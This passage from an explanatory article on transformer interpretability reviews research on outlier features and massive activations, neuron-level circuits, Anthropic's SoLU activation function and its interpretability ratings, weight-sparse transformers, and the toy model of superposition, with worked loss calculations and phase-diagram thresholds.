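Larger experiments also point to a combination of causes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that outliers were reduced by lowering the learning rate or by raising Adam's ε, which weakens its per-weight scaling. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam in a rotated basis learned during training, reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. The paper's measure of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over many inputs, and its minimum is 1, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

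He and colleagues also trained models with Adam but without normalization layers, making other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, this kept peak kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 in a standard model. They attributed the extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and Adam's separate scaling of each weight.

Much of this work aimed to make models run well in low-precision formats, where one extreme value stretches the range the format must cover and leaves little precision for the other values. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without producing outliers. They used Muon, an optimizer that doesn't scale each weight separately, single-scale normalization, and extra matrices next to the embedding and unembedding.

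In a comparison on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam, 1,575.12 with Muon alone, and 0.04 with all three changes. Because Adam still trained the embeddings in the Muon-only model, the result doesn't rule out Adam as a cause. It does show that replacing the optimizer in most of a network may reduce kurtosis very little.

### Outliers with a function

An optimizer could determine where outliers appear even if they serve a function in the model. This is most plausible for massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, usually at the first token. They tend to accompany attention sinks. Ordinary softmax weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to some token, often the first.

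Changing the optimizer reduced outliers much less at the first token than at later ones. In a longer run of the 130-million-parameter model, Kaul and colleagues found that OrthoAdam alone reduced average kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first token. Adding the modified softmax reduced it to 7.3 at later tokens and 10.1 at the first. Park and colleagues still found attention sinks in their model without outliers, though, so a sink doesn't always require massive activations.

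Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream must serve as both a workspace and the source of the output. Vemula split the residual stream into one stream that layers could overwrite and a protected stream that supplied the output. A massive activation still formed in the protected stream at both 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the largest coordinate's average size was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer, but the activation was more concentrated on the first token than in the standard model.

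Vemula took this as evidence that the model relies on such activations. But all the models in each comparison used the same optimizer, so the experiment has little bearing on why the activations lie on coordinate axes.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracks these coordinates through training. It compares three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, that differed only in their random seed. No two versions shared any of their three largest coordinates at the sink token. In one run, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and their share of the squared length of the token's vector rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. By the symmetry argument, the same vector spread over many coordinates would have been just as useful to the next layer.

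The differences between seeds alone are not evidence for the 2021 symmetry argument. Reordering MLP neurons also leaves a network's function unchanged, so an MLP feature could also appear at a different neuron number in each run. The vector departs from the simple prediction because so few coordinates carry nearly all of it.

The same study provides evidence that Adam helps maintain the large coordinates. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. For the weights that write to the large coordinates, the raw gradients were about 100 times too weak to counteract this shrinkage. After Adam rescaled them, they were strong enough, while the equivalent force on randomly chosen coordinates remained near zero. McClendon and colleagues couldn't explain why some of the large coordinates survived and others faded.

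These results contradict the expectation that residual stream coordinates will be statistically alike. The original argument about what a transformer computes still holds, because it was based on the architecture, not the training process. It is less clear whether the special coordinates have readable meanings. Kaul and colleagues suspected that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature, since the same coordinates are large regardless of the input. But Caples and Neuhaus mentioned early evidence that some learned features align with them.

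Some recent work uses "privileged" in a different sense. In a 2026 study of 18 models, Guda took the unembedding vector of a model's predicted token and examined how the rest of the residual stream varies around it. Scrambling the few remaining directions with the most variation changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. When a random 12-dimensional subspace was scrambled instead, the output typically matched the original for more than 20 tokens. High-variance directions carry more of the activation, so part of this difference may reflect a larger disturbance. These directions would rotate along with the residual stream and its matrices, so they can be important to the model without making any coordinate axis special.

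### Circuits made of neurons

The 2021 argument implies the opposite for MLP activations. The activation function fixes the axes there, so single neurons should at least be candidates for meaningful units. Many researchers still turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions and describe each activation as a combination of a few of them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier comparisons had underestimated neurons. Earlier studies had often represented the neuron basis by MLP outputs, which have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used MLP activations to search for circuits, which are small sets of internal units that account for a particular behaviour.

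They also replaced integrated gradients, the usual method for estimating a unit's importance, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between two versions of an input, which took 10 backward passes in their setup. RelP needs only one, because it treats quantities such as attention patterns and normalization scales as constants for a given input, which makes the remaining calculation linear. They used this approximation only to choose the units and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

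The main task was subject-verb agreement, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, including some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each pattern, the researchers selected units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested those units on another 40 pairs.

To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and measured how much higher the model still scored the correct verb than the incorrect one. If the full model has a gap of 4 points and a model with every unit averaged has none, a circuit that preserves a gap of 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. They also averaged the circuit's units while leaving the others intact, which should remove the gap if the circuit contains everything relevant.

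With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position.

The factor of 100 fits the 2021 distinction well. A single neuron's contribution spreads over many output coordinates, so Arora and colleagues hypothesized that a circuit that needs one neuron may need many of those coordinates. Their comparison also increases the number of coordinates per layer, from 4,096 outputs to 14,336 neurons, which could explain some of the improvement.

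The researchers then examined how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

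Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group also switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in the dataset. This shows that individual neurons can have a specific causal role. It doesn't make the whole circuit easy to read, because the clear account of the Dallas example relies on a hand-picked subset of fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons.

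### Sparse circuits and superposition

A small neuron circuit is compatible with superposition, because a circuit includes only the neurons that matter for one behaviour, while superposition concerns how many features a layer represents across all its inputs. Suppose a layer represents 50,000 features with 14,336 neurons, and each feature uses five neurons. A task involving ten features would need at most 50 neurons from that layer. Many of those neurons would also respond to unrelated features on other inputs, but a test of subject-verb agreement would not show this.

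Some neurons in the Dallas circuit have descriptions that fit their group only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". These mismatches might come from features sharing neurons, from broader features or from poor descriptions. Arora and colleagues suggested that the gated MLP layers in newer models, which multiply two values to get each neuron's activation, may represent more features while keeping activations sparse.

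The results count against a stronger claim often made alongside superposition, that neurons are too mixed to be useful units of analysis. If each feature were spread thinly over thousands of neurons, 200 neurons could hardly control subject-verb agreement. The findings fit a layer in which each feature is spread over relatively few neurons, or "partially basis-aligned" in the toy-models paper's terms. They can't show whether the layer has more features than neurons.

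## SoLU: an activation function meant to make neurons readable

If an activation function makes features more likely to align with neurons, a different one might strengthen that effect. Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in the SoLU paper on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They pointed out that researchers who reverse engineer neural networks also choose the architecture, as if someone deciphering a program could first redesign the processor it runs on.

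### Making neurons compete

GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input.

Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which does the same job for a whole list of numbers at once:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

SoLU stands for softmax linear unit, and the star means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Softmax raises e to the power of each coordinate and divides each result by their total. The neurons' multipliers therefore sum to one, so one can grow only if others shrink.

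| Input | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. GeLU leaves both almost unchanged, but SoLU keeps 95% of the first vector's length and only 25% of the second's. A model therefore passes on a much stronger signal if it puts an important feature on a single neuron than if it spreads the feature across several. In (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU reduces the two small values almost to zero. This is useful if they are interference, but SoLU would do the same to a weakly active feature that had its own neuron.

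Neurons suppress each other more strongly in a real layer. If one of 4,096 neurons has an input of 4 and the rest are at zero, SoLU shrinks the 4 to about 0.05, because the other neurons' multipliers add up to nearly one. An input of 10 would become 8.4. The overall size of the layer's output can therefore vary greatly between tokens.

### The cost in performance

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller. The performance loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This removed the performance loss.

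"Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU models that included the extra LayerNorm with standard models at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the paper converted them into ratios of model size. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters that matched the loss of a standard model with 2 billion would score 2. Every SoLU model scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. Neither design was consistently better across seven sets of test tasks. SoLU did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

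The comparison probably isn't biased in SoLU's favor, since the researchers reused settings chosen for standard models. They cared about matching those models' performance because training a large model cost millions of dollars, and a company would be reluctant to spend millions more to get the same performance with more readable neurons.

### Rating 660 neurons

Working out what a neuron does can take a long investigation, so Elhage and colleagues used a quicker test of whether a rater could find a plausible meaning for it. The rater saw about 20 text snippets containing tokens that strongly activated the neuron, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about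 music.

The raters judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from a standard model at each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They also judged 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which model each one came from.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The control model's share was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, so LayerNorm may have provided some of the benefit by itself.

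With 60 neurons per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points. A gap of about 25 points that recurs at four sizes is well outside what chance would usually produce. But the 9-point gap at 64 layers is compatible with no benefit, and also with a benefit as large as in the smaller models. The control result is similarly uncertain. Elhage and colleagues suggested that large models may represent subtler concepts that raters can't recognise in two minutes, or that something about training deep models weakens the effect, but they didn't know which was right.

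All three raters co-wrote the paper, which credits this analysis to Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Blinding kept them from knowingly favouring SoLU neurons, but as colleagues they may share a loose idea of what counts as a coherent theme. One rater found about 20% of the standard neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two, while all three found about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. This rater seems to have been stricter, particularly about ignoring small activations.

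### What the readable neurons detected

The one-layer model allowed a better check on a neuron's meaning than reading a few snippets. Because there are no later layers, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens it makes more or less likely, apart from the effects of normalization. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Consistent with this, its weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered those of common English words.

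In larger models, many neurons in early layers assembled tokens into words. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", and three others responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Some neurons in middle layers were more abstract, such as one that fired on numbers only when they counted people. Neurons in late layers often did the reverse of early ones, turning words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and promoted "rag", which helps the model spell out "stragglers" token by token.

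Elhage and colleagues found these examples by browsing and did not systematically compare SoLU models with standard ones. But SoLU allowed them to begin interpreting the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress before.

### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU suppresses

Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of a vector's coordinates, multiplying the whole vector by a positive number doesn't change the result. SoLU divides every coordinate by the same positive total, Z = Σ exp(xᵢ), and LayerNorm cancels that division:

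LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x) / Z) = LN(x * exp(x))

Take the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0). SoLU turns them into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), so one output is more than five times as large as the other. LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A faint pattern spread over several neurons can therefore reach the next matrix at full strength. (A perfectly even vector such as (1, 1, 1, 1) is an exception, because subtracting the mean leaves nothing.)

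Neurons within a single vector still compete to some extent, because x * exp(x) exaggerates the differences between their inputs. Inputs of 4 and 1, for example, give outputs in a ratio of about 80 to 1 before LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Elhage and colleagues proposed that, as a result, features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are active, while features spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present.

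The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model uses the activations after it. The total Z affected what the raters saw but not what the model computed. A model trained with x * exp(x) and LayerNorm would be the same model, but its neurons would have different lists of strongest activations. Dividing by Z moves tokens on which many neurons are active together down these lists, and those may be the tokens where a neuron looks least coherent. Part of the improvement in the ratings could come from showing raters the activations before LayerNorm.

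The researchers looked for hidden features by comparing text that activated neurons to different degrees, before and after LayerNorm. One author examined a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The author wasn't blinded and studied only one neuron this way, but the result agreed with the group's impression of many others.

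### Is this evidence for superposition?

SoLU on its own suppresses features spread over several neurons, and performance falls. Adding LayerNorm lets these features through again and performance recovers, but unrelated text then weakly activates the neurons. A model that relied on superposition would behave this way, and Elhage and colleagues called the recovery "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemanticity.

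This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model without superposition could behave the same way. LayerNorm may have helped for the reason the researchers first had in mind, by fixing the scale of the activations. A useful control would have been to multiply SoLU's output by a constant, which would correct the average scale without boosting weak vectors more than strong ones.

SoLU also weakens features that have their own neurons when many of them are active at once. If a token activates 20 such features equally strongly, each keeps at most a twentieth of its strength, because their multipliers can't add up to more than one. A model that needs many features at once would lose performance and recover it with LayerNorm, even if every neuron had exactly one meaning.

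Features can also be spread over neurons without outnumbering them, like the dog and car features that lay along two perpendicular diagonals. SoLU would suppress those too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, notes that conclusively demonstrating superposition requires finding more features than neurons. The SoLU experiments didn't count features, so they are decent evidence only for the weaker claim that models benefit from activity spread over several neurons.

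It isn't settled whether monosemantic neurons generally make models perform worse. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites one study in which models improved as their neurons became less monosemantic and another in which monosemanticity rose with model capacity.

### Why Anthropic gave up on clean neurons

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the SoLU paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped that such neurons would also tend to have one meaning when they fire weakly, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least for models designed, like those using SoLU, to have clean strong activations. The "left" and "right" neuron was an earlier example of what the ratings could miss. The researchers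 still thought that a coherent set of strong activations might point to a neuron's main feature, but they no longer considered such coherence a good guide for choosing architectures.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that Anthropic had abandoned the architectural approach. The team had trained models with maximum sparsity, where only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition because features can't be represented by overlapping combinations of neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

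They explained this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each example in the data contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model's cross-entropy loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token.

1. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss in that case. In the other three-quarters of cases it must guess among three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
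2. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models, which train on this kind of loss, will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few cleanly. The same isn't necessarily true of an autoencoder trained to minimise squared error, which was one reason they turned to using sparse autoencoders on language models that were already trained.

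The argument also weakens the case for superposition that rested on SoLU, since polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. But the argument depends on a shortage of neurons, because with four the same model could give each feature its own neuron and have no loss. The example is a good reason to doubt that sparse activations alone will produce monosemantic neurons, but it leaves open how much a far wider layer could help.

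Other researchers continued to use SoLU. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automatic method for explaining neurons on a six-block SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adapted the function to small image networks to limit interference.

### Removing most of the weights

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treated SoLU's LayerNorm problem as a reason to constrain a whole network instead of one step in it. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had already tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number until about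 1 in 1,000 remained in their sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily collect a feature from dozens of places or spread one over them.

Requiring sparse weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. An arbitrary rotation of the stream would mix its coordinates and turn weight matrices made mostly of zeros into ones with few zeros, so a model that must keep its weights sparse can't absorb such a rotation. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues could often assign meanings to single coordinates of the stream, and its kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser.

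Circuit size was the measure of interpretability. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the circuit was the smallest set of components found that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing a Python string with the right quotation mark has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

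A circuit for nested lists estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, because the explanation predicted an error it was not designed to account for.

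Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts were still spread over components that also did other jobs, especially in more complex tasks. They didn't expect anyone to train a leading model this way, but they hoped to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also hoped to train sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between their activations. In an early test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

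### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. But the search for a small circuit could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. Drori invented a task in which the correct word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when", and after the same sentence about Leo was "is". A circuit of about 30 components got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 components for predicting "she" or "he".

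LayerNorm also caused problems in the search for circuits. Deleting components makes the final activation vector smaller, so the last LayerNorm scales up what is left. A few components that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model can then produce it on their own. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their full-model values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. Drori took these results as a criticism of the search method, not of sparse training itself.

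Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs meant to identify those places. To test a program, they restored the weight only in the places the program identified, then only in all the other places. A good program should recover most of the lost performance in the first case and very little in the second.

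They repeated the test on ten samples of text that the language model hadn't seen. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in a sparse model trained by Drori, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights more readable, although most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

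### Wider layers with fewer active neurons

Some newer models return to SoLU's original idea of limiting activity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) objected that SoLU only shrinks most activations, which can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them. Their model keeps the eight strongest activations in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero. To compensate, each layer has 8,192 neurons, which is 32 times the width of the residual stream instead of the usual 4. They trained the five-layer model on short children's stories.

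A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to guess which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half did, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 86.6% for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide layers. Width alone therefore explains little of the gain. Unlike the 2022 ratings, the test includes examples that don't activate the neuron, but it still favours strong activations over weak ones.

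The sparse layer has to be wider to match a dense model's loss, and the dense model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons. Across 35 models, though, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tries to reduce the compute needed for very wide sparse layers by using only some groups of units for each input.

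The largest of these newer models, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, was designed for a different kind of readability: its output can be traced to concepts people can understand, as well as to parts of the input and the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who trained it, found in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that its internal representations matched such concepts better as training runs grew larger. They also found it competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This trend is more encouraging than SoLU's weak result at 64 layers, but it doesn't show whether single neurons in large models can be made readable.

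Korznikov and colleagues also used the small sparse model to observe superposition more directly than SoLU had allowed. They trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, whose neurons they could already interpret. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture.

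## The basic toy model: when a network stores more features than dimensions

The SoLU experiments couldn't count features directly, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic features in the toy-models paper. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and reconstruct the list. The trained weights show which features a network kept and whether those features share dimensions.

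In one example, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five.

### The data and the network

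The input is a vector x with n entries, each giving the strength of one feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that the feature is active. Features are independent and usually share the same S. Each feature has an importance I_i, which weights its error in the loss.

This design rests on three assumptions about real features:

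- **They are sparse.** Most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.
- **They outnumber neurons.** A language model might benefit from representing every person anyone has ever written about.
- **They differ in importance.** A floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, while many other features would barely improve it.

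The even spread between 0 and 1 was an arbitrary choice.

The network compresses x into a hidden vector h with m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then produces a reconstruction x′. Elhage and colleagues compared two versions:

h = Wx

Linear model: x′ = Wᵀh + b

ReLU-output model: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i is the direction that represents feature i. The compression is linear because the hypothesis being tested is that features are directions. Because the reconstruction also uses W, the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If all the directions had length 1 and were perpendicular, this would recover every feature exactly. Reusing W also makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature, which a separate read-out matrix would leave in doubt.

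The bias b lets the network output a dropped feature's average value, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. The final ReLU imitates a real network, where later layers would normally apply an activation function when they use the features.

The hidden vector has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis. The experiment therefore tests how many features fit into h, not whether they align with neurons. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, notes that this design also lets one see what the network has learned by plotting WᵀW and b. A diagonal entry of WᵀW near 1 means the network represents the feature, and a nonzero off-diagonal entry means two features interfere.

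Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², summed over features and inputs

### Why the linear model gains nothing from sharing

Elhage and colleagues explained the linear case by adapting a 2014 result on networks without activation functions by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. The loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

L ~ Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j · W_i)²

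The first term, feature benefit, shrinks to zero as each feature's vector approaches length 1. The second term, interference, grows when vectors aren't perpendicular.

Suppose a network has one dimension for two features with importances 1 and 0.5, so that W is a pair of numbers. Keeping only the more important feature, with W = [1, 0], gives a loss of 0.5. Storing both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], removes that loss but adds 1.5 from interference. A compromise such as [0.9, −0.44] gives a loss of about 0.6. No choice of W gives a loss below 0.5. If the features are equally important, some compromises give the same loss as dropping one feature, but none gives a lower loss.

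The linear model generally keeps the m most important features, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation. Sparsity doesn't change which features it keeps, because making every feature rarer reduces all their variances by the same factor. According to *The Persian Rug* (2024), when all the features are alike, the linear model's loss falls linearly as its hidden dimension grows. Each new dimension removes one feature's worth of error.

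### What ReLU changes

If feature i is the only active feature and has strength 1, the ReLU model's loss is:

I_i(1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

This is the linear formula with ReLU added, so the interference term now depends on the sign of the dot product. If W_i and W_j point in opposite directions, feature i produces a signal of −1 in the read-out for feature j. The linear model would output −1, an error as large as the feature itself. ReLU turns it into 0, which is correct because feature j is absent. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is active.

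Positive interference does increase the loss. A negative bias can remove small amounts of it, but it also weakens the output for a feature that is present, unless the network lengthens the feature's vector.

This argument assumes that only one feature is active at a time, which is why sparsity matters. With 20 features, about 61% of inputs contain two or more active features at a density of 0.1, but fewer than 2% do at a density of 0.01. When several features are active, their interference can add up and also distort the read-outs of features that are present. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the extreme case where every input has exactly one active feature, which allows an exact formula for the loss.

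### Runs with 20 and 80 features

Elhage and colleagues used two measurements to describe each trained network. The length of W_i, the vector for feature i, is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. To see whether a feature shares its dimension, they projected all the other vectors onto its direction and added the squares. A total of 0 means no other feature shares its dimension. A total of 1 or more means a group of other features can activate its read-out as strongly as the feature itself does.

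The first set of runs had 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Importance fell by 30% from each feature to the next, so the last feature was about a thousandth as important as the first. The linear model kept the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when features were always active.

As the features became sparser, the ReLU model began to store more features than it had dimensions. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs pointing in opposite directions (antipodal pairs), while the most important features kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions, and positive interference and negative biases appeared. A larger set of runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results.

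These runs show that superposition can arise from ordinary training when features are sparse and outnumber the model's dimensions. The two models differ only in the final ReLU, so the comparison also shows that the ReLU makes the extra features possible. The experiments don't show that the same trade-off occurs in language models, because the experimenters chose the feature sparsity, the feature importance and the task.

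### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. Take two equally important features and one hidden dimension.

With W = [1, 0], the network drops the second feature and reconstructs the first perfectly. The best constant output for the second feature is its average, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected squared error is then the second feature's variance. The average of its square is p/3, so the variance is p/3 − p²/4.

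Two features can share one dimension if W = [1, −1] and there is no bias. Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, with strengths 0.9 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the strength of the weaker feature. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

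Sharing is better when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Density p | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At a density of p = 0.1, sharing adds about a ninth as much loss as dropping a feature. Its advantage grows as features become rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature falls roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing falls with p².

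The 4/7 threshold depends on the model's assumptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same case with features that are either fully on or off. Sharing then gives an average loss of 2p², because both features are lost completely whenever both are on. This is better than ignoring the second feature when p is below 1/2. If the network can output the average for the dropped feature, as in the calculation above, the threshold falls to 1/3. Features of varying strength can share at higher values of p because at least one is often weak when both are on.

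### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues then trained this two-feature network over a grid of settings. They varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the density of both from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions. The network ignores the extra feature in one, stores it in superposition in another and gives it the only dimension in the third. They called this a phase diagram, the physics term for a map of when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

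They also drew a theoretical version by calculating the loss of the three arrangements [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] and marking the best one at each point. The formulas above show roughly where the boundaries lie. If the extra feature has importance I ≤ 1, dropping it gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), while sharing gives (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is again 4/7 for equally important features, but only 0.16 when the extra feature is a tenth as important as the first. It is lower because sharing adds error to the more important feature, while the only benefit is representing the less important one.

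This helps explain why sharing began among the less important features in the 20-feature runs. By the same formula, having the fifth and sixth features share a dimension lowers the loss at densities below 0.51, but having the first and sixth share one lowers it only at densities below 0.24.

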